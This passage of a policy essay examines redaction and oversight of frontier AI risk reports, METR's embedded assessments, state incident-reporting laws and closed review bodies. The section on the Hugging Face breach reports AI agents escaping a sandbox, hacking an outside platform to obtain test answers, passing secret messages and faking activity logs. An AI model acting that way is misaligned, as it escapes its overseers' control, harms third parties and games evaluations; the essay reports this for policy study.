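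A developer can also legally avoid the rule on redactions by leaving a fact out of a summary. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and an omission from a summary is not a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to mark the gap, give a reason or keep the missing material.

In May 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave the public only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey had too few respondents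 and its questions were too coarse. A better rule would require developers to list the evidence behind each conclusion and mark which items the public cannot see.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR is the closest thing AI has to an independent reader of both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. Anthropic shared both drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR read a version of a later sabotage report that included five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026).

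Companies' rights over what outside reviewers publish have varied. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. According to METR, each company had the right to approve which of its non-public evidence appeared, but none had editorial control. A company with a right of approval can keep evidence secret by doing nothing, rather than having to choose what to remove, as it would with a right to redact.

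On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

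### The November assessment

By then METR was working on its most important assessment of Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

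Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of this speedup and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The latter included key intermediate measures, estimates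 of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas SB 53 allows redactions only on its listed grounds. METR's assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so different terms may have applied. METR's arrangement was stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because an outside organization had seen the redacted material. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

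### What a reader can still conclude

Anthropic could remove METR's evidence but could not change METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR's competence and honesty can therefore give the main finding real weight, though how much the missing evidence matters depends on the claim.

The claim about speed is the easiest to assess because METR published the results of its benchmark analysis. Its score, which combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is not much narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from the benchmarks. The two ranges measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the hidden evidence did not establish the speed very precisely.

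The missing evidence probably matters more for the claims about causes and the future. Benchmark scores cannot show whether AI caused 40% or 80% of the acceleration, or whether some bottleneck will soon slow it down. Readers have only METR's word on these points, and METR conceded that they have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts' views would be most useful on such evidence, because the conclusion depends so much on the assessor's judgment.

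People still draw strong conclusions from the published findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed among METR's central conclusions that it had observed no bottleneck, and complained about Anthropic's redactions on the subject. He wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors by themselves, may be less than a year away. Anthropic removed the evidence he would need to test that extrapolation.

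By contrast, readers lost little from the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, one of the METR staff involved, said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Readers can know this only because an assessor who had seen the missing passages was free to describe their effect.

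METR had not seen everything at Anthropic, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also reported this, which matters because a dropped check leaves no redaction to alert readers.

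### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

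In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which was below two, but it left out the company's doubt, and readers of the public version could not have known that. The case shows why someone should compare whole documents and not only the passages marked as redacted, since careful wording can mislead as much as a redaction. METR's review also did not become public until November 5, by which time a developer could have replaced its best model.

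### Parliament asks for the original

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic to either hand over the unredacted November assessment or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the removed information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White also broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That is some further evidence for them, since Anthropic has seen everything, but the company is not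 neutral, because rapid progress may please investors as well as alarm legislators.

Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent the company from sharing it with his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

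Byrne is right that the two questions are separate. Anthropic's stated reason concerns rivals, and showing the document to a committee that keeps it secret would not help them. Anthropic could object that a committee might leak the document, but it did not make that argument in its letter.

The phrase "could accelerate other AI developers" also combines a commercial reason and a safety reason. Rivals who learn a faster way to train models will reduce Anthropic's lead and, if AI is advancing too quickly, make everyone less safe. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, so the safety reason may well be sincere. But the commercial reason alone would have led the company to make the same redactions, so readers can't tell from them which reason mattered. Requiring the company to give a separate reason for each redacted passage would help.

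### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier, and one reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR.

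Having four assessors reduces the damage if one becomes too friendly with the company, and METR can now compare two developers from the inside. But an assessor with a limited scope may find nothing wrong because the problem is outside that scope. Readers therefore need to know each assessor's scope as well as its findings.

OpenAI's right to request a delay in publication could be useful or harmful. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several, and OpenAI says it patched the ones affecting its production systems, though METR has not verified this. Delaying the details until a weakness is patched makes sense, but delaying them until a new model has gone on sale would mostly protect the company. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an assessor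 that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree. Assessors should therefore publish the length of each delay and the reason for it.

### Sorting facts about internal use

Redaction is simpler if everyone agrees in advance which kinds of fact are sensitive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, tried to identify them for models that companies use on important internal tasks, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining their own infrastructure. Their definition includes models that customers can also use, because it is based on the access a model has inside the company.

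They discuss the benefits and risks of disclosing facts in four categories, but leave the final division between public and private reports to later work. Their arguments suggest roughly this arrangement:

| Category | Publish | Redact or summarize | Regulators and assessors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; broad differences from public models | Share of computing power used by internal models | Exact computing figures; relation to public models, until a short delay has passed |
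| Usage | Kinds of task; share of changes to the training process that human experts review | Workflows, in general terms | Specific training processes that use the models; how long models work without human steering |
| Safety measures | Methods for training good behavior | Monitoring systems and filters | Detailed documents on safeguards; weaknesses found in tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; how staff can raise concerns | Internal reviews and audits | Which employees have access; audit details |

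Charnock and colleagues would start by having companies disclose four things: which worrying behaviors they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models differ in capability from their public ones, what safety measures apply, and how much of the work on the training process is reviewed by human experts. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. To save work, developers could base it on the confidential summaries they already owe California and New York, with sensitive passages removed. The public would then get a redacted version of the documents that California decided in September 2025 to keep confidential.

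The proposal is sensible, but it gives too much weight to sparing companies embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could agree to keep reviews confidential to limit damage to a company's reputation, which would make companies more open to scrutiny. They also point out that a company under pressure to publish might avoid examining itself too closely. This is a real problem, but the public needs to know when a company has a bad safety record. SB 53 also does not include a company's reputation among its grounds for redaction.

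Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. The August report suggests this is too optimistic. Anthropic's public sentence was on the record, but an assessor needed the private version to show what was missing.

They also worry that a company that reveals a sharp shift of computing power to internal AI research might provoke its competitors to make the same shift. METR's published conclusion could have this effect too, since rivals can already learn from it that Anthropic is moving faster. The redacted evidence would also show them how to catch up, so there is a stronger case for keeping it secret.

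### Who should decide

A company knows best what its rivals and attackers could use, so it will rarely reveal its own secrets by mistake. It is much more likely to hide too much, because it gains from hiding failures and suffers little when the public is misinformed. It may also reveal too much when others would bear the harm, for example by advertising an impressive hacking ability or publishing a fact that becomes dangerous when combined with a competitor's report.

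An outside assessor has less reason to hide a company's failures than the company does, but it needs the company's permission to keep working. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Such conflicts might lead an assessor to soften a criticism or accept a redaction it should contest.

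An assessor could also expose confidential information, because it may not recognize what a competitor would find valuable and because thieves could target it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level staff refer to unreleased models by codename. Even so, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident.

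A regulator can require a company to hand over the unredacted report, but it would probably hide more than any other checker. Officials will be blamed if they release a dangerous sentence, while hardly anyone will notice if they keep a harmless one secret. The European Commission did not examine X's risk report before refusing to release it, and a US federal employee who wrongly releases a trade secret can face prosecution. Officials may also redact passages that show their own mistakes. When they do reveal too much, it is probably because they lack the expertise to see which details would help an attacker.

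Since the company, the assessor and the regulator tend to make different mistakes, they could check each other. The company would mark the passages to redact and give its reasons, the assessor would report how the removals affect the findings, and the regulator would keep the unredacted report and settle disputes.

A regulator would not have to read every redaction. The EPA, for example, must review at least a quarter of most types of secrecy claims. If a company makes 100 redactions, 10 of them improper, and officials check 25 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper redaction. But if only one redaction hides something important, they have a 75% chance of missing it. Random checks are therefore better at detecting widespread improper redaction than a single serious concealment. To find a single serious concealment, officials should start with the redacted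 passages that the assessor has named as important to its conclusions. In Anthropic's case, these would be the redacted items in METR's table.

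## Aggregate reports and what they can reveal

An aggregate report combines many filings into one summary, so readers can see what is going wrong across an industry without learning which company was responsible for which event. Readers of a redacted report, by contrast, still know which company it concerns.

An aggregate report detailed enough to be useful may let readers work out which company an entry describes, but removing the detail may leave them with no useful information. An agency with thousands of filings can usually avoid both problems. This is harder in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of large developers and they may report only a few incidents a year.

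### The annual reports in California

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Each report covers only the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one. The office does not have to review reports from the public, so an incident that only an outsider reported might never be included.

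The Attorney General must produce a parallel report on warnings from employees, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025). Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits disclosing. The Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

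Officials must apply these exclusions to the annual report, however useful a detail might be, although they can weigh the risks and still send the Legislature an individual incident report. They do not have to mark what they removed, whereas a developer that redacts its published framework must describe and justify each redaction. If the annual report has no entry for stolen model weights, readers cannot tell whether no theft occurred or officials removed the entry.

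The extra protection for employees makes sense because the reader they have most to fear is their employer. If the Attorney General wrote that an employee had warned about a skipped safety test, the public could not identify the employee, but the company might be able to by remembering who objected at the time. The Attorney General could more safely describe how the office handled the warnings, such as how many led to an investigation.

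The statute sends both reports to the Legislature and the Governor and does not mention the public. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly described amendments that would have required the Attorney General to "publish" one annual summary of incidents and employee reports, but the enacted text uses "transmit". The change probably matters little, though a duty to publish would have settled whether the public can see the reports. The exemption from public records requests covers the filings and does not mention the annual reports, so a journalist could presumably request those reports. The state's online register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature also has an entry for the Attorney General's report, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a column for a web address that is still empty because nothing is due yet.

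### New York's wider report

New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028. Its exclusions match California's, but its required contents are broader. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires the new office in the Department of Financial Services to include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, relevant developments, and any changes to the law it recommends.

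The rest of the office's report could matter more than the incident counts. Only the information about incidents must be anonymized and aggregated, so the office could discuss a pattern in developers' internal-use summaries or explain why a kind of accident keeps happening. California's report has no obvious place for either, though the statute does not forbid officials from adding them.

New York's law names nine recipients: the Governor, four legislative leaders, and the chair and ranking member of two committees. In the New York State Senate announcement *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor promised that the office would "publish" an annual report on AI safety. The law doesn't require publication, but the office's power to consider additional publication requirements suggests that nobody would object if it published the report.

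### Four incidents and six developers

Even a few filings can cause problems. In a hypothetical year, six developers, A to F, report four incidents in total, one in each of the four categories in the legal definition. The news covered two of them.

| Category | Filed | Count if officials suppress anything below three | In the news | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 1 | Withheld | Developer A | 0 |
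| Injury after loss of control | 1 | Withheld | Developer B | 0 |
| Injury after theft or alteration of weights | 1 | Withheld | No | 1 |
| Deception of the developer by a model | 1 | Withheld | No | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Statistical agencies often suppress small counts to protect the people or firms behind them. A rule against publishing any count below three would remove every row of this table except the total, so the public would learn that four incidents happened but not what kind. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, does not release counts from 1 to 10, a rule that would remove the total as well.

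Without a suppression rule, a reader can subtract the two incidents in the news from the totals. That leaves one theft and one case of deception, which belong to two of C, D, E and F if no company filed twice. For each of these four companies, the chance that its model deceived it rises from one in six to one in four.

A rival can infer more than an outsider because it knows what it filed. If C filed the theft, it knows that the deception happened at D, E or F. If C also believes that only D has a model capable of it, C will conclude that it happened there. Wrong guesses also do damage, since an outsider who suspects all four remaining companies of losing control of a deceptive model is unfair to three of them.

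### Pooling years and states

The simplest remedy is to wait and report several years together. At the same rate, three years would produce twelve incidents, and if they were spread evenly, each category would have three, just enough to satisfy the rule. But real incidents would not be spread so evenly, and some categories would probably stay blank. A breakdown covering 2026 to 2028 would also arrive in 2029, long after developers had replaced the models involved.

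Pooling state reports would be of limited help. New York's law covers the same developers as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A developer would normally file the same incident in both states, so four filings in each would likely describe the same four incidents, and adding them together would double the apparent number.

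One state's report can reveal a figure that another state withheld. In January 2028, California and New York will both report on incidents from 2027. If California withholds a small count and New York publishes it, readers can work out the missing number. Before publishing, the two offices should agree on the same rule for withholding small counts and compare their lists of incidents. New York would probably have to do the comparing, because California's list of permitted recipients may not include another state's agency.

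Reports from the European Union would add new events, because its Code of Practice covers incidents that the American states leave out, such as a theft of model weights that harms nobody. The problem is mostly that the American definitions are narrow.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. They used the flaw to move between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because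 they had reasoned that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

This looks like exactly the kind of event an incident law should catch. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that California, New York and Illinois, which define critical safety incidents identically, arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. Three of the four categories require physical injury or very large losses, and the attack caused neither. The fourth has three conditions, and the breach would have to meet all of them:

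- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its own developer. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception. Their reading fits the words of the statute better.
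- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest condition to meet, because almost any gain in capability increases the possible damage, and the breach was still a long way from mass injury.

California's officials reached the same conclusion with more confidence. On August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings are much better evidence of deception than officials had on August 10, but they do not settle whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk.

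Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover these incidents either. KQED added that other developers' silence does not rule out similar incidents.

California's first annual report could therefore report zero incidents for a year in which AI agents attacked several outside organizations. A legislator who read it without following the news might conclude that the industry was safe. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, so a zero could also mean that companies had not filed. The office could prevent much of this confusion by stating how many filings and publicly known incidents it judged to be outside the definition.

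The state is now pursuing the details by other means. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and has subpoenaed OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law.

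### Lowering the threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to report should depend on whether an event would change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced capability in fields like biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They observe that the present rules require a company to already know things that officials would normally learn from the report, such as whether a model really deceived the company. Because a filing in California needs little more than a date and a short description, they see room to require many more. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and the full account later.

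A wider duty would also make the annual reports easier to write. If the six hypothetical developers filed 60 incidents and near misses, with 15 in each category, a reader who subtracted two known cases would be left with 58 and could not tell which company filed them. Officials would still need to check who filed the reports, because a large count would do little to protect a company that filed 13 of the 15 deception cases. The rule should therefore require a minimum number of companies in each category as well as a minimum number of incidents.

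California has no automatic way to make this change. Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature would have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects incidents to become more frequent and serious as AI improves, and lists adequate incident reporting among the problems California still has to solve.

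### Lessons instead of counts

A count is often the least useful thing officials could publish about an incident. Reporting one "loss of control" incident would not have helped another developer avoid what happened to OpenAI, but explaining that models had escaped through the service that fetched their software packages would have helped, because other developers may run similar services.

Outside experts showed the value of such details in July, when they analyzed the breach from the few facts available. Arnold and Llerena collected the experts' questions about how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long the breach went undetected, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. An annual report could answer these questions across several incidents, for example by stating how long developers typically took to notice that a model had left its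 test environment.

Published lessons from incidents can also identify a company. Any informed reader would think of OpenAI on reading about a model that broke into a hosting platform to steal test answers. Because there are so few developers, a full account of a striking incident is nearly always recognizable. Officials can publish the technical lesson without the story, after other developers have had time to check their own systems. If an incident is already public, anonymity protects nobody, so officials might as well name the company.

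### How aviation does it

The best-known system for learning from anonymous reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

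The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to run the program. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 in a typical year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts read the reports and sometimes call the sender for more information. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and add many of the reports to a searchable public database. Each entry gives the month but not the day. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and alerts the authorities to urgent hazards. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional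 violation if the person reported it within ten days.

The system publishes full narratives because it receives so many reports that the people in them are hard to identify. Hundreds of crews may have descended too early on a night approach, whereas a description of an AI model's attack on another company might fit only one incident. The counts are still unreliable because reporting is voluntary. NASA warns that its data can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, since a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting. The database is valuable mainly for its explanations of why problems happen, and AI regulators could provide similar explanations even with few filings.

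AI regulators could also copy the separation between the body that collects reports and the body that punishes. New York's office does both jobs to some extent. It collects the filings, makes the rules and must consider alerting the Attorney General, who can sue. California's employees send their warnings straight to its Attorney General. The current arrangement does little to encourage openness. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't, and OpenAI was subpoenaed after making its own disclosures, though Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

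A neutral collector of reports would be best suited to near misses. Engineers at AI companies could report a failed monitor or a test that nearly went wrong, much as pilots report near misses, and there are many more engineers than companies. Offering companies immunity for serious harm would be harder to justify, and aviation does not offer it.

### Trends without names

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, aggregates its own measurements instead of companies' filings. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models since late 2023 and described the results without naming the models. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but this took about ten minutes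 for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

These results avoid some of the problems with incident counts. The institute chose what to measure and knows how many models it tested, so a low number can't result from a company deciding not to file. A trend across dozens of models is informative even if readers can't identify any one of them. A legislator deciding how quickly to act probably needs the trend most.

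Leaving out the models' names weakens accountability. A hospital choosing between two models would want to know which one's safeguards took ten minutes to break. The developer with the weaker safeguards faces no public pressure to improve them, and its rival gets no credit. The institute probably withholds the names partly because developers give it access voluntarily, and a published ranking might lead some of them to stop. It could reduce this problem by naming a model once its developer had replaced it, when the result would be less useful to attackers and less damaging to sales.

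### China's lists of registered services

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the registered services. Its first national list, in April 2024, had 117 entries, and the total reached 302 by the end of that year. Each entry gives the name of the model, the company, its location and the date, but no explanation.

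The assessments behind the lists are not public. Companies test their services against a national standard that covers 31 risks, many of them concerning political and social content, but the lists do not include scores. They also include only approved services, so a service may be missing because the regulator refused it, the application is pending, or the company never applied.

A public list of registered chatbots helps people check a company but not the regulator. A customer can confirm that a chatbot is registered, and a journalist can ask about one that is not. But people outside the regulator can't tell whether officials treated two similar services alike, because they would need to know the reasons for each decision.

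Even so, the Chinese public can see which services their regulator has accepted, while Americans don't know which models the NSA has reviewed. A list of those models, published without dates once they were on sale, would not explain any decisions, but members of Congress could use it to see which models to ask about.

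## Review by bodies allowed to see the secrets

A member of Congress who knew which models the NSA had reviewed would know what to ask about, but might need secret documents to judge the answers. Democracies often handle this by letting a few people read what the public cannot and report back. Whether these reviewers can adequately substitute for the public depends on five conditions.

The reviewer needs full access to the original records, because someone who only hears a briefing relies on the agency to mention its own mistakes. It must be independent of the agency, which should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss it. It needs enough technical competence to notice that a test was badly designed. Its findings must have consequences, though on Bovens's definition somebody else may impose them. And it must be free to publish a verdict without the agency's permission, even just "the agency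 broke its own rules". If a reviewer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems, didn't look, or objected and was overruled.

The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence from the regulator | Technical competence | Consequences | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Whatever the agency hands over, unless the majority issues a subpoena | Strong, apart from party loyalty | Weak | Strong: laws, budgets, hearings | Slow for classified material |
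| Inspector general | Strong within one agency | Moderate: the president can dismiss many of them | Moderate | Recommendations only | Good, after redaction |
| Judge reading withheld records | Strong for the records in dispute | Strong | Weak | Can order release | Good |
| European Ombudsman | Strong for the records in dispute | Strong | Weak | Recommendations only | Good |
| EU scientific panel | Partly through the Commission | Moderate: the Commission selects members | Strong | Can prompt an evaluation | No express right |
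| Employees who report concerns | Deep but narrow | Strong, though they depend on the company | Strong | None of their own | Poor |

### Congress and the unpublished framework

In April 2026, before the June order, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week. Much of what Congress knows about the models therefore comes from the companies that make them.

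There is no public evidence that any congressional committee has read the federal framework for reviewing those models. On August 3, two days after the framework was due, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff's office published. The senators asked who decides whether a model is too dangerous, by what standards and under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. They also asked what authority officials rely on when they tell a company, formally or informally, to modify a model, including when the alternative is an export control.

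One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, 2026). He would be among the first members of Congress to see a sensitive security program, and he probably would not have asked these questions if he already had the answers. But the letter is weak evidence about later months. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still seeking answers, this time about industry's influence on the framework. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to the framework among the things outsiders do not know. Even so, officials may have shown it privately to a few committee leaders.

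Even a private showing might not give full access. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that White House staff showed companies the final version in August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory. A committee treated the same way could not compare the text with what officials later did.

Federal law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA's reviews might count, but officials could argue that testing a company's product before release isn't intelligence work. A committee could settle the matter with a subpoena, but the majority party usually controls that power, and the five senators belonged to the minority. In 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers.

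Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, also asked in June about reports that officials had directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked why the center had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and noted that it had lost one leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had a new name and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The center probably has more technical skill than any congressional committee, but officials can silence or redirect it too easily for it to stand in for the public.

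Congress could create a sturdier body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills that would give a new Commerce Department regulator power to block dangerous models. The regulator would face the same pressures as the testing center unless Congress also protected its leadership and its right to publish. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Like embedded assessors, these auditors can check the developers but have no role in checking the officials.

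A committee that gets access can achieve a great deal, though slowly. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reading more than six million pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. It concluded that the agency had misled Congress, the White House and the public about how well its methods worked. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers the committee was using. The committee approved its report in December 2012 and published a redacted summary of about 500 pages two years later, after long arguments with the CIA over what to remove. The full report of about 6,700 pages remains classified.

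State legislators have less information because SB 53 doesn't require California officials to send them any incident reports. A legislator who receives none can tell only from the anonymized annual report whether there were no incidents or officials chose not to share the reports.

### A secret court and the telephone records

The clearest warning about closed review comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States. The court meets in secret, and until 2015 it normally heard only from the government. Its members are federal judges with lifetime appointments, so it had about as much independence and legal power as a closed reviewer could have.

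In May 2006, the court approved a new use of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. The government argued that the call records of nearly everyone in the country met this test, because a terrorist's calls would be somewhere among them and analysts could find the connections only if they had the whole collection. Telephone companies began sending the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, though not what they said. Analysts could begin a search only from a number with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism, but they could then follow the chain of contacts three steps out from that number.

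For the next seven years, the public did not know that the law allowed this. More than a dozen judges renewed the approval, over thirty times in all. None fully explained in writing why everyone's records were relevant until August 2013, two months after the *Guardian* published one of the orders, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

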